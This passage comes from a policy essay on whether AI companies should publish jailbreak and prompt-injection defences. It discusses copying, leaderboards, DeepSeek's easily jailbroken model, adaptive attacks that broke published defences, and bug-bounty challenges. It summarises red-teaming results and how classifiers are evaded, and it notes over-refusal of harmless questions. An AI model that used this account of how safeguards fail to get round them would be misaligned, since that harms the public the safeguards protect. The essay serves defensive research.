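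Much of the benefit of copying is therefore speed. A published recipe could shorten that year, and the company could reuse most of the work on its next model, so the defence would be ready when the model was. The defence would then give a few months of protection against misuse of each new capability. The estimates are averages, though, and a particular skill, such as planning a cyberattack on a power station, might take more or less time to reach open-weight models.

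The value of a few months' delay depends on how people use it. In cybersecurity, defenders with early access to a strong model can find and repair flaws before attackers get a similar one. But Gleave points out that some hospitals take over a year to install security updates, so three months would do little for them. In biology, no equivalent of a software update would make people immune to a new virus, so a short delay mostly postpones the danger.

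The objection is weaker for attackers with little skill or money. The most capable open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people will use a hosted version, where copied filters would work as well as they do on Grok.

Some defences also survive the release of a model's weights. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can provide less of it even after someone has removed its refusals. Gleave says several groups have shown this can work, and OpenAI used it for its open-weight gpt-oss models. He thinks it hasn't become standard because nobody wants to interfere with the most expensive stage of training. FAR.AI can test such changes on a near-copy of a small Nvidia model for about $100,000 a run, which most companies could afford. For open-weight models, publishing results on data filtering would probably help more than publishing another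 classifier.

### Less duplicated work

Companies also waste effort when each has to make the same discoveries. Suppose a defence takes one team 12 months to develop, and another team could adapt a published version in four. Four companies working separately would spend 48 team-months, but if one published and the others adapted its work, they would spend 24. The four months is only a guess, and adapting a ready-made classifier would take much less time than adapting a probe.

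Companies already pool some of this knowledge. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes emerging practice in building and testing safeguards against weapons, cyber and autonomy risks. An engineer at a new company could read it in an afternoon and avoid some basic mistakes, though it can't replace experience with real attacks.

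A company that replaces a weak defence with a copy of a strong one usually makes the public safer. An attacker needs only one service's defence to fail, so different defences across services give him more chances to succeed. Suppose he has a 10% chance of breaking any given defence. If two companies use identical defences, his chance of getting help from either is 10%. If they use different ones that fail independently, it is 19%. Different defences do help when they are layered within a single service, because an attacker has to get past all of them. However, anyone who breaks a shared defence has access to every service that uses it until the defence is repaired.

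Separate research has benefits. Google might never have designed a probe for very long inputs if it had copied Anthropic's. But no one seems to gain much when a second company spends weeks discovering that bad training examples make a classifier worse.

### A way to judge the laggards

A company with weak safeguards can claim that strong ones would cost too much or annoy too many customers. This claim is harder to believe once a competitor has published a filter that adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of traffic. FAR.AI based its Minimal Standard on this idea and included only attacks that existing defences can stop. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need the most testing.

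Some evidence suggests that public comparisons change behaviour, at least for a while. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI describes a test of whether models would try to persuade people to accept extremist ideas. After it gave the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, newer versions of their models tried far less often, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases. But when *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test, GPT and Claude had continued to improve, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, so Google had apparently lost the improvement by its next major model.

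Companies can also rise quickly in security rankings. In August 2026 the security company F5 ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last (F5, 2026). A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks a newer model, Grok 4.7 High, third. It isn't clear whether Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, copied other companies' defences, built its own or responded to the bad publicity.

Which companies count as laggards depends heavily on the test. In Cisco's tests, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did rather badly against single messages but had the lowest failure rate of all 15 models, about 8%, against attacks spread over several messages. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rose from about 18% against single messages to 73% against the longer attacks. Google is ahead on prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the start-up Gray Swan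 compromised Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for an open-weight Nvidia model. Anthropic's models came close behind Google's. A company that leads in one kind of defence may therefore have something to copy from other developers in another.

A ranking based only on harmful requests also rewards companies for refusing too much. Gleave recalled that when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the service treated this as a biology question and switched him to a less capable model. FAR.AI's leaderboard gives Anthropic full marks for blocking attacks and deducts nothing for such mistakes. Scale AI's *Fortress* is fairer in this respect because it pairs each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one and reports how often a model refuses the harmless ones.

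Companies don't agree on which failures are serious. Gleave says his team reported what it considered a severe universal jailbreak to one developer and was told that a fix was not on the roadmap, while another developer treated the same kind of result as an emergency. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research centre GovAI, warns that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Until there is one, a company that does badly on one leaderboard can usually find another where it does well.

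## How much do developers publish, and do others adopt it?

### Counting papers

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Ten of them, or 13%, were about robustness, which is roughly one every three months from the three companies combined. Another 39% were about methods of training models on human feedback, and 24% were about interpretability, the study of what a model's internal calculations mean.

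This count stops about six months before Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers*, so it leaves out most of the defences that another developer might want to copy today. It is also only a rough measure of work on jailbreaks. Delaney and colleagues counted research on any unusual input as robustness, whether or not an attacker had chosen the input. They also put each paper only in the category that fitted it best, so a paper on human feedback that also made a model harder to jailbreak would count only as human feedback.

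A count of papers misses work that a company keeps to itself or publishes in another form. It probably understates the amount of robustness research in particular, since Delaney and colleagues think interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish but some robustness research is not. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's layered safeguards comes from documents such as *Path to Astra*, which is about a product and wouldn't count as a paper.

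*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, a larger and later count by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, or about one in eight. Five companies (the same three, plus Meta and Microsoft) contributed to 383 of the safety and reliability papers, and six American universities contributed to 795. The researchers used one of OpenAI's models to help sort the papers and left out system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's risks and safeguards.

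Strauss and colleagues didn't report a separate figure for jailbreak defences. They did find that companies increasingly concentrate on aligning and testing models before release, whereas filters and account monitoring operate after release. A business that builds on a rented model may not get all the protections that the developer puts in its own app, but they found little or no published research on how widely, or how well, such businesses add their own guardrails. That makes it hard to tell whether published defences get used.

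Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety papers than any of the six universities did, so the companies' papers are read. But citations are poor evidence of adoption, because most people who cite a paper on filters don't run a chat service.

AI Lab Watch scored seven companies in July 2025 on the two subjects that matter most here.

| Company | Boosting safety research | Misuse prevention |
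|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 68% | 12% |
| Google DeepMind | 56% | 4% |
| OpenAI | 37% | 5% |
| Meta | 28% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 15% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |

The first column covers more than publishing, because companies also get credit for mentoring outside researchers or giving them deep access to models. Stein-Perlman said the scores on particular criteria were largely judgement calls. Still, the only three companies with any credit for preventing misuse were also the three that did most for safety research. The simplest explanation is that a company that takes safety seriously tends to do both. Published research had not been enough to raise the other companies' misuse scores above zero, although Anthropic's classifier paper had been out for only about five months when the scores were given.

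### What stays unpublished

Outsiders can't count the work that companies leave unpublished, so the evidence on it is mostly anecdotal. The most direct statement is in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) by Calvin French-Owen, who worked there for about a year. He wrote that most of OpenAI's safety work isn't published and that the company should do more to get it out. He was otherwise warm about OpenAI and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But he helped build Codex, the company's coding agent, rather than its safety systems, and he called his account a "little window" into a big place.

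Rich Barton-Cooper's *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing that most of the company's research relevant to existential risk does get published. Both this and French-Owen's apparently opposite statement can be true, because Gao was talking about threats to humanity's survival, while the safety work French-Owen saw was mainly practical and included bioweapons and prompt injection. If both men are right, OpenAI publishes a smaller share of its work on safeguards, which other developers could most easily copy, than of its work on more speculative dangers. However, two people's impressions are weak evidence for this.

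Other staff gave different accounts, either to Barton-Cooper or in public writing. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, recalled pushback on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. Gao cautioned that he might be unusually good at ignoring such pressure. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that publishing required a growing number of approvals, and found it much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. Another former employee remembered that the Superalignment team, which OpenAI has since disbanded, was mostly free to publish.

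Anthropic's staff gave a more favourable account. In late 2023 one of them told Barton-Cooper that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, but that some work stayed private. More recently, a lead researcher told him that people there are generally very free to publish, though teams weigh a paper's likely usefulness against the effort of writing it. All of this is hearsay from perhaps half a dozen people, most of them anonymous, and none of it is specifically about filters.

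Barton-Cooper is confident that frontier developers keep some safety research private, but much less sure why. He suspects that most of it goes unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time. An engineer who spends a week tuning a filter may not think the result is worth a paper, even if another company would find it more useful than a new theory.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former scientists there, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company had a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could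 publish. One researcher couldn't imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, for general use. Researchers also said the company held back work that made its own models look weaker than others, and work that exposed flaws in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

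These rules covered research in general, and they haven't stopped Google from publishing on safeguards. Its 2026 paper on probes for Gemini even reported that the selected probe missed 42% of disguised attacks. But an embargo could still matter a good deal if it applied to a new defence, because competitors would start copying it six months late. By one estimate, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, so attackers could have the same capability without any filter before a competitor had read the paper.

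The trend may be wider than one company. In 2025, more than a dozen AI professionals described to CNBC an industry-wide shift from open research towards products (*AI research takes a backseat to profits*). Former Meta employees said the company had given its main research unit lower priority than the group that builds its AI products. Like the earlier accounts, these are anecdotal and don't separate safeguards from other research.

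Developers also have some control over what outsiders publish about them. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* ("Control instead of safety"), which relays an October 2026 report by Reuters, Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new independent evaluators, although the evaluators choose their own methods and reach their own conclusions. OpenAI usually removes confidential information from evaluators' reports. In a report on an incident in which autonomous agents disrupted Hugging Face's infrastructure, OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis, though the researchers said their main conclusions remained. Evaluators are among the few outsiders who may see which defences a company uses, so these restrictions make it harder to find out which developers have adopted which defences.

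### When companies introduced their defences

System cards and risk frameworks are unreliable sources for dating defences. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the results of its safety tests, and OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1. A company may also use a defence for months before mentioning it. The table below therefore gives the dates when defences became public or went into use, as far as developers and outside testers have disclosed them, but it can't show who first had the idea.

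| Date | Developer | What it introduced or disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Announced Constitutional Classifiers, its filters on requests and answers |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Deployed them with Claude Opus 4 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Deployed several layers of defence with ChatGPT agent |
| During 2025 | Meta | Disclosed that it uses LlamaFirewall, which includes an input classifier, in its own products |
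| During 2025 | DeepSeek | Described a keyword check followed by a model's review, for R1 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic | Began a month's trial of a probe and a second classifier on real traffic |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Announced a pilot of trusted access for verified cybersecurity users |
| During 2026 | Google DeepMind | Published designs for probes that detect requests for cyberattacks |
| During 2026 | OpenAI | Added activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 |
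| July 2026 | SpaceXAI (xAI) | Grok 4.5 resisted universal jailbreaks in biology, unlike Grok 4.3 |

The dates for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent come from FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, which attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated improvement. The last row is an inference from FAR.AI's tests, which show that something changed between the two versions of Grok, but not whether SpaceXAI added a classifier, improved the model's refusals or did something else.

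Account monitoring is the defence whose start date is hardest to establish. Users notice it only when the company acts against their accounts, and the company can tighten it at any time without releasing a new model. OpenAI disclosed account-level controls for GPT-5.5-Cyber in 2026, but it probably monitored accounts in some way much earlier.

OpenAI's layered defences came about five months after Anthropic announced its classifiers and two months after Anthropic deployed them. Gleave thinks such safeguards take about a year of work. If so, OpenAI had probably started before it could read Anthropic's paper, and could have borrowed only details from it.

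A shared problem may explain the timing better. Models were beginning to reach the levels of danger at which the companies' own rules called for stronger protection, and the companies had similar plans for dealing with misuse. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes the basic plan for models accessed through a company's servers as using classifiers to block bad outputs. Two companies expecting the same danger and following the same general plan could easily have finished within a few months of each other.

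The papers show that the companies read each other's work. Google used an Anthropic probe design as a baseline, and Anthropic quoted OpenAI's description of its topic filter. But neither example shows that a company used another's design in a product.

The clearest copying has happened outside the frontier companies. Astroware openly built HaloGuard from the recipe in Anthropic's paper. FAR.AI took a different part of the same paper, a method of grading an answer against a prepared list of the harmful points it might contain, and used it to test Anthropic's competitors. This is a real benefit of publication, though not the one supporters mostly have in mind. Even if a weak frontier developer never uses the paper to build a filter, the paper helped outsiders measure how weak that developer's safeguards were.

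### DeepSeek's safeguards, a year later

Outsiders tested DeepSeek's models before and after most of these defences became public. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1. According to Fortune (2025), it blocked none of them.

In May 2026 FAR.AI published a test of a much newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every harmful request they made directly, in domains that included weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried three simple attacks that required no expertise in machine learning. The attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. FAR.AI estimated that the easiest took an attacker about 15 minutes and the hardest two and a half hours. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology,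 chemistry and coding, so its answers were probably about as good as it could give.

One of the three attacks had circulated on social media since the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new model. This is unusual among leading developers. When FAR.AI prepared its leaderboard, it rewrote public attacks because it expected companies to have blocked the well-known wording. Blocking an attack that anyone can find online requires no secret research, and in 2024 Anthropic researchers had published a method for doing it quickly.

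The two tests used different prompts, so they can't measure DeepSeek's progress exactly. But V4-Pro refused every direct request, which suggests that DeepSeek put some effort into training it to refuse. The company had apparently not given the model an effective layered defence like those Anthropic and OpenAI were using by mid-2025.

DeepSeek almost certainly knew of the idea, because its own 2025 paper in *Nature* described a system for R1 in which a second model reviewed risky conversations. Struppek and colleagues ran their attacks through DeepSeek's official service, where the company controls the servers and could have used such a system. The test doesn't show whether DeepSeek hadn't applied the system to that service or to the new model, or whether the attacks got past it. In either case, the company had published a workable defence, and its newest model was still extremely easy to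 jailbreak.

The company may also have had less reason to put a filter on its official service. V4-Pro is an open-weight model, so the company can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, and a filter would stop only attackers who lack the hardware or skill to run the model themselves. There are presumably many of them, but the company might still see a weaker case than Anthropic does for spending its engineers' time on a filter.

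FAR.AI has since used a jailbroken V4-Pro to write many of the dangerous questions for its leaderboard, and other open-weight models to rate them, because closed models often refused.

### Copying and its rivals

A company that launches a two-step filter a few months after Anthropic publishes a paper on one may have copied the paper. But its engineers could also have had the same idea, or it could have hired someone who had built such a filter elsewhere. A regulator or a large customer might have asked for it. The explanation matters because only copying from the paper is a reason to publish more.

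Independent invention is common in this industry. French-Owen recalls that unrelated teams at OpenAI often converged on similar ideas. Three or four prototypes of Codex were circulating before the company chose one to launch, and he found about half a dozen separate pieces of software for jobs such as managing queues. If teams within one company duplicate each other's work this often, similar designs at two companies are weak evidence of copying. Running a cheap check before an expensive one is also a fairly obvious way to save money, so two companies could arrive at it independently.

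Anthropic and Google seem to have developed similar probes independently. Both probes average scores over a short run of tokens, but they differ in the length of the run and how they weight the scores, and each company arrived at its design while solving its own problem.

Engineers also take knowledge with them when they change employers. French-Owen describes a "very significant" flow of engineers from Meta to OpenAI, and says much of OpenAI's basic infrastructure resembled Meta's. OpenAI had even rebuilt its own version of TAO, a Meta system for storing data. An engineer who has spent two years tuning filters could carry that experience to a new employer in the same way, though French-Owen's example isn't about safeguards. A former OpenAI researcher told Barton-Cooper that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which would mostly help companies whose staff live near each other.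 If defences spread this way, it may explain why companies in San Francisco have similar protection and a company in Hangzhou doesn't.

Government pressure could lead companies to build similar defences at about the same time without reading each other's papers. FAR.AI notes that governments around the world increasingly expect robust safeguards, and Gleave says companies protected biology first partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it. FAR.AI's results fit the theory that these commitments, not published rules, determined what the companies worked on. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in chemistry for both Grok and Gemini, and biology was the only domain where it found none. Yet the only detailed rules that Anthropic published with its 2025 classifiers were for chemical weapons, so if other companies had mainly followed what Anthropic published, chemistry would probably be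 among their better-protected subjects. This isn't conclusive, because harmful chemistry is harder to separate from ordinary industry.

Customer demand probably explains another part of the pattern. Google leads in Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection but did badly in FAR.AI's tests of whether models help with weapons and cyberattacks. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different versions of Gemini. But Google had read and contributed to the published research on both problems, so a lack of public knowledge can't explain the difference. Because prompt injection harms paying customers and help with weapons mostly harms other people, a company that followed its customers' priorities would get results roughly like Google's.

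The most convincing evidence for separating these explanations would be a company's own record of its decisions. If the engineers' first design document cites a competitor's paper and the work starts the following week, they copied it. If the first version of the code is older than the paper, it wasn't copied from it, although the engineers may have used the paper later to improve it. Interviews with the people involved would help, but memories are unreliable and companies like to describe their work as original.

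To detect copying, outsiders would have to look for arbitrary details. Many teams might think of averaging a probe's scores, but few would independently choose to average over 16 tokens, with the same weighting in training and the same mixture of probe and classifier scores. A second system with all three would almost certainly have come from Anthropic's paper or from someone who had worked on its probe. Employment records could help distinguish the two by showing whether the company had hired such a person shortly before. A defence adopted because a law requires it should appear near the law's deadline, in the countries where the law applies, while one adopted because customers want it should appear first in the products that big businesses buy.

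A statistical comparison would be much less useful because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose researchers could find twelve suitable companies, which is more than exist. They follow six after one defence is published, and six that lack a similar defence because its inventor kept it private. Within a year, five of the first group have adopted the published defence and two of the second have built the private one for themselves. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

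Finding out whether developers adopt published defences depends on the companies' own records, which they could disclose with little downside. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have begun to experiment with structured documents about their safeguards, modelled on the safety cases that other industries use to argue that a system is safe enough. If such a document also named the papers, datasets and outside code behind each defence, and the month the company began using it, anyone could check how widely developers had adopted a published defence. Attackers would learn very little from the document, since they could already read the papers it named.

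## Does publishing a defence help attackers?

A paper that shows other developers how to build a jailbreak filter also shows attackers something about how to get past it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes a way to judge whether publishing helps attackers or defenders more. It was written after OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of that decision borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish the software flaws they find. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments would hold for AI.

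### Weighing what each side gains

Shevlane and Dafoe first consider what attackers would know anyway. Publication gives an attacker little if he could discover the same thing himself or get it from other attackers. They then consider whether he can use what is published. He has to notice the research and understand it, and he may need money or skills that it doesn't supply. He may also have to turn knowledge meant for defence into an attack. Their example is the design of a detection system, which can help someone avoid detection.

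Publication therefore most helps people in the "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. An amateur can't do much with a paper on probes, and a large intelligence agency may not need it. Ideas mostly help skilled people, code helps less skilled ones, and trained weights help those who can't afford the training.

Defenders, like attackers, gain only from information that they didn't already know and are able to use. Their gain also depends on how many more people will work on a solution once they hear of the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it spreads. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone over the internet. But when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key in 2003, locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was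 to replace the whole lock system.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same work. They think each researcher should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. They also consider only how publication affects deliberate misuse, so research that fails their test might still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

### Why openness may help less in AI

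AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are hard to patch. No software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice, for example. Shevlane and Dafoe mention criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone.

Shevlane and Dafoe also doubt that detection solves the problem, because attackers can train their systems against the detector. The team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news for research, removed the articles its detector caught and found the remaining ones harder to detect, unless the detector had trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe cite this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. They add that the defenders are often large technology companies, which could probably have worked out the useful ideas themselves. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good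 in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

They were mainly thinking of research that gives attackers new abilities, so their conclusion doesn't transfer directly to safeguards. The argument about social habits is weak here because a company that runs its model on its own servers can replace a classifier for all its users at once, much as it would fix a website. The argument about detectors is much stronger, since a classifier is a detector. Their point about large companies also has some merit, since Google did badly in FAR.AI's tests despite publishing its own research on probes.

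AI has also changed some of the facts the framework depends on. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic will soon start publishing the serious software flaws it finds 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. Anthropic says it is making the change because models help write fixes faster and a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. Keeping a weakness secret achieves less if attackers will soon discover it anyway.

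Jailbreaks may not follow the same pattern. Even for software, Anthropic is still holding back serious reports that have passed the old deadline, and it will negotiate longer periods for flaws that require a change to an internet protocol. A weakness in a classifier's basic design seems closer to a protocol flaw than to a faulty line of code. Anthropic took about a year to publish a replacement for its first classifier design.

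### Kerckhoffs's principle

The opposing view dates back to at least 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later told designers to assume that "the enemy knows the system being used". Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, explain how this became the accepted view in computer security and ask what AI developers could learn from it.

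Critics of relying on secrecy admit that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. But they say that designers who count on secrecy may become overconfident, and that outsiders can't point out flaws in a system they can't see. For this reason NIST, the American standards agency, chooses new ciphers through public competitions in which anyone may attack the candidates.

Hall and colleagues use anonymisation, the removal of identifying details from personal data, as a case study. Organisations used to publish "anonymised" records, such as people's Netflix histories, although some experts had doubts. The organisations became more careful only after researchers showed publicly that they could identify people in the data. Private warnings might not have worked, but publishing the findings couldn't help anyone whose records were already online.

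The principle doesn't require a developer to disclose everything. Hall and colleagues accept secrecy as one measure among several, and cite security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the flaws those people find.

A cipher suits the principle unusually well because only a small key has to stay secret. A 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values. A computer trying a trillion a second would need roughly ten billion billion years to try them all, and a wrong guess doesn't reveal how close it was. If the key leaks, the owner can replace it and keep the same design.

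A classifier has no such key. It learns a boundary between harmful and harmless text from examples, and anyone who can use the service can explore that boundary, because each refusal reveals a little about where it is. The developer can move the boundary by retraining, but this is slower than changing a key, and the new version may miss some of the same harmful text.

No one can prove that a classifier is secure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that "harmful" has no formal definition and that attackers can type anything they like. They find that researchers cannot formally quantify the security of any existing defence for language models. A developer can only test its classifier by having people attack it.

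Hall and colleagues also note that an AI system can become less useful when its developer reveals what it measures, and they know of no good equivalent in security research. The reason is Goodhart's law, under which a measure, such as a classifier's score, stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

Some defences come much closer to meeting Kerckhoffs's standard. Bob, for example, could read every paper about CaMeL and still be unable to add a line to the email assistant's program. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that defences that survive adaptive attacks tend to rely on things an attacker can't easily change, such as where a piece of text came from. A developer loses little by publishing a defence of this kind.

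### What happens when researchers attack published defences

In the study mentioned earlier, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attacks got past 12 published defences, most of which had done well in their original tests.

The attackers knew how each defence worked, but many of these defences would probably have failed even if they had not been published. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the attackers saw only the results of their attempts. On one small model, the best attack's success rate, averaged across several defences, was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% when the attackers could adapt. On another model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

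Commercial models have also failed this way. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker that learned from each response. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every embedded secret. The attacker got every secret from Gemini and GPT-5.4 within ten rounds, without needing a paper that explained how Google or OpenAI had trained them.

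The same researchers tested nine defensive set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This doesn't mean that output filters in general are unbreakable, because this one only had to check for a known secret, which is presumably much easier than judging whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous.

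A company that copies a defence because of its published results may get very little protection. It could even become less safe if its managers take the results as a reason to release a more dangerous model. Other developers shouldn't assume that a defence works until people who have studied it have tried hard to break it.

However, these tests also support publication. Researchers could find the weaknesses in the 12 defences because the designers had described them publicly. If the designers had kept them private, the defences would have been just as weak, and their owners might have gone on trusting them. Secrecy also makes progress harder to measure. Rando and colleagues note that developers often patch closed models without saying so, which protects users but leaves researchers unsure which version they tested.

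### What Anthropic learned from outsiders

Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who explains that armies keep maps of their minefields secret because they have little to learn from outsiders. Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer of jailbreak filters, by contrast, has a lot to learn from outsiders.

Anthropic announced Constitutional Classifiers on 3 February 2025 and opened a public challenge the same day. For a week, anyone could try to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants could read the paper describing the defence before they started.

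Nearly 14,000 people tried Anthropic's jailbreak challenge. The 339 who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It paid the four $55,000 in total. The universal jailbreak is probably the one that Anthropic later counted against its first-generation system.

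Participants had some advantages over a real attacker. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might learn this only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a real service it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. But a well-funded group could keep trying for far longer than a week.

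The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic's earlier bounty rewarded only universal jailbreaks, because a method that worked on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. This criticism matters most for small projects, such as the single plan that the GAO's investigators wanted.

More testing led Anthropic to change its design. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got the older system to answer every target question in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They reported taking 27 hours on average to find each one. They found only one such jailbreak for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. One case is too few for a precise comparison, but outsiders found a fault that Anthropic's own tests had missed, then helped show that the repair worked. Anthropic published the fault and the design that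 addresses it in the same paper.

Anthropic has since relied more on confidential testing. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased version. *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a permanent programme, in place by March 2026, that pays up to $35,000 and concentrates on biological threats. Participants get free access to a model with the latest live classifiers. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they can't reveal details of the classifiers or any jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed the jailbreak. Anthropic also takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne.

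OpenAI similarly excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but invites researchers to private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026).

A developer can therefore get much of the scrutiny that Kerckhoffs's followers want without publishing its system. But other companies don't benefit from a confidential report, and one that has copied the classifier may keep using it without knowing that somebody has broken it.

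### When many services use the same classifier

In the earlier example, an attacker had a 10% chance of breaking each company's defence. Suppose there are now six services instead of two, and they either use separate defences that fail independently or all share one defence.

| | Six separate defences | One shared defence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one service fails | 47% | 10% |
| Chance that all six fail | one in a million | 10% |
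| Average number of services that fail | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For someone who wants help with a weapon, only the first row matters. He would be worse off with a shared defence unless it were nearly five times as easy to break as the separate ones. But a criminal who uses prompt injection to steal from email users gains more with each service he breaks. On average he breaks the same number either way, but when he breaks a shared defence he can rob the users of all six services before anyone repairs it. Sharing is therefore riskier for defences against prompt injection than for filters on weapons questions.

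A shared classifier is a more valuable target, so attackers would probably work harder to break it. But more defenders would also look for its faults, and a single fix could protect every company that installed it.

In practice, separate defences are less independent than assumed in the table. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who compared programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. A model trained to imitate a larger one may also inherit its flaws, a risk that *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*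 (2026) calls "vulnerability monoculture".

Still, separately trained classifiers can have very different weaknesses. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) tested four classifiers that judge images. Attacks tuned to one classifier worked on it 76% to 86% of the time, but on the others less than 4% of the time. These attacks made a classifier flag harmless pictures, so the figures might be different for attacks that get harmful text through. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that attacks carried over between defences of the same type, but it covered models trained to give correct answers despite hostile inputs, and its authors did not expect detectors to share weaknesses in the same way.

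This evidence favours publishing the recipe for a classifier over publishing its weights. Companies that download the same weights will share every blind spot, at least until they retrain the classifier, but they will share only some if each trains its own from the same paper.

Classifiers can share false positives too. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes how one person can be rejected by every firm when they all use the same model. A toxicologist refused by Claude might also be refused by every other assistant. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using one algorithm makes such exclusion more likely. They were writing about decisions such as hiring and lending, but their doubt seems reasonable here too, because questions about nerve toxins are difficult for any filter. The toxicologist might be refused everywhere even if each company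 had built its own.

### A design, a classifier and its training data

Whether a developer should publish a defence depends heavily on what it would release. For a weapons filter, that could be the design, the trained classifier the developer currently uses, or the examples used to train it.

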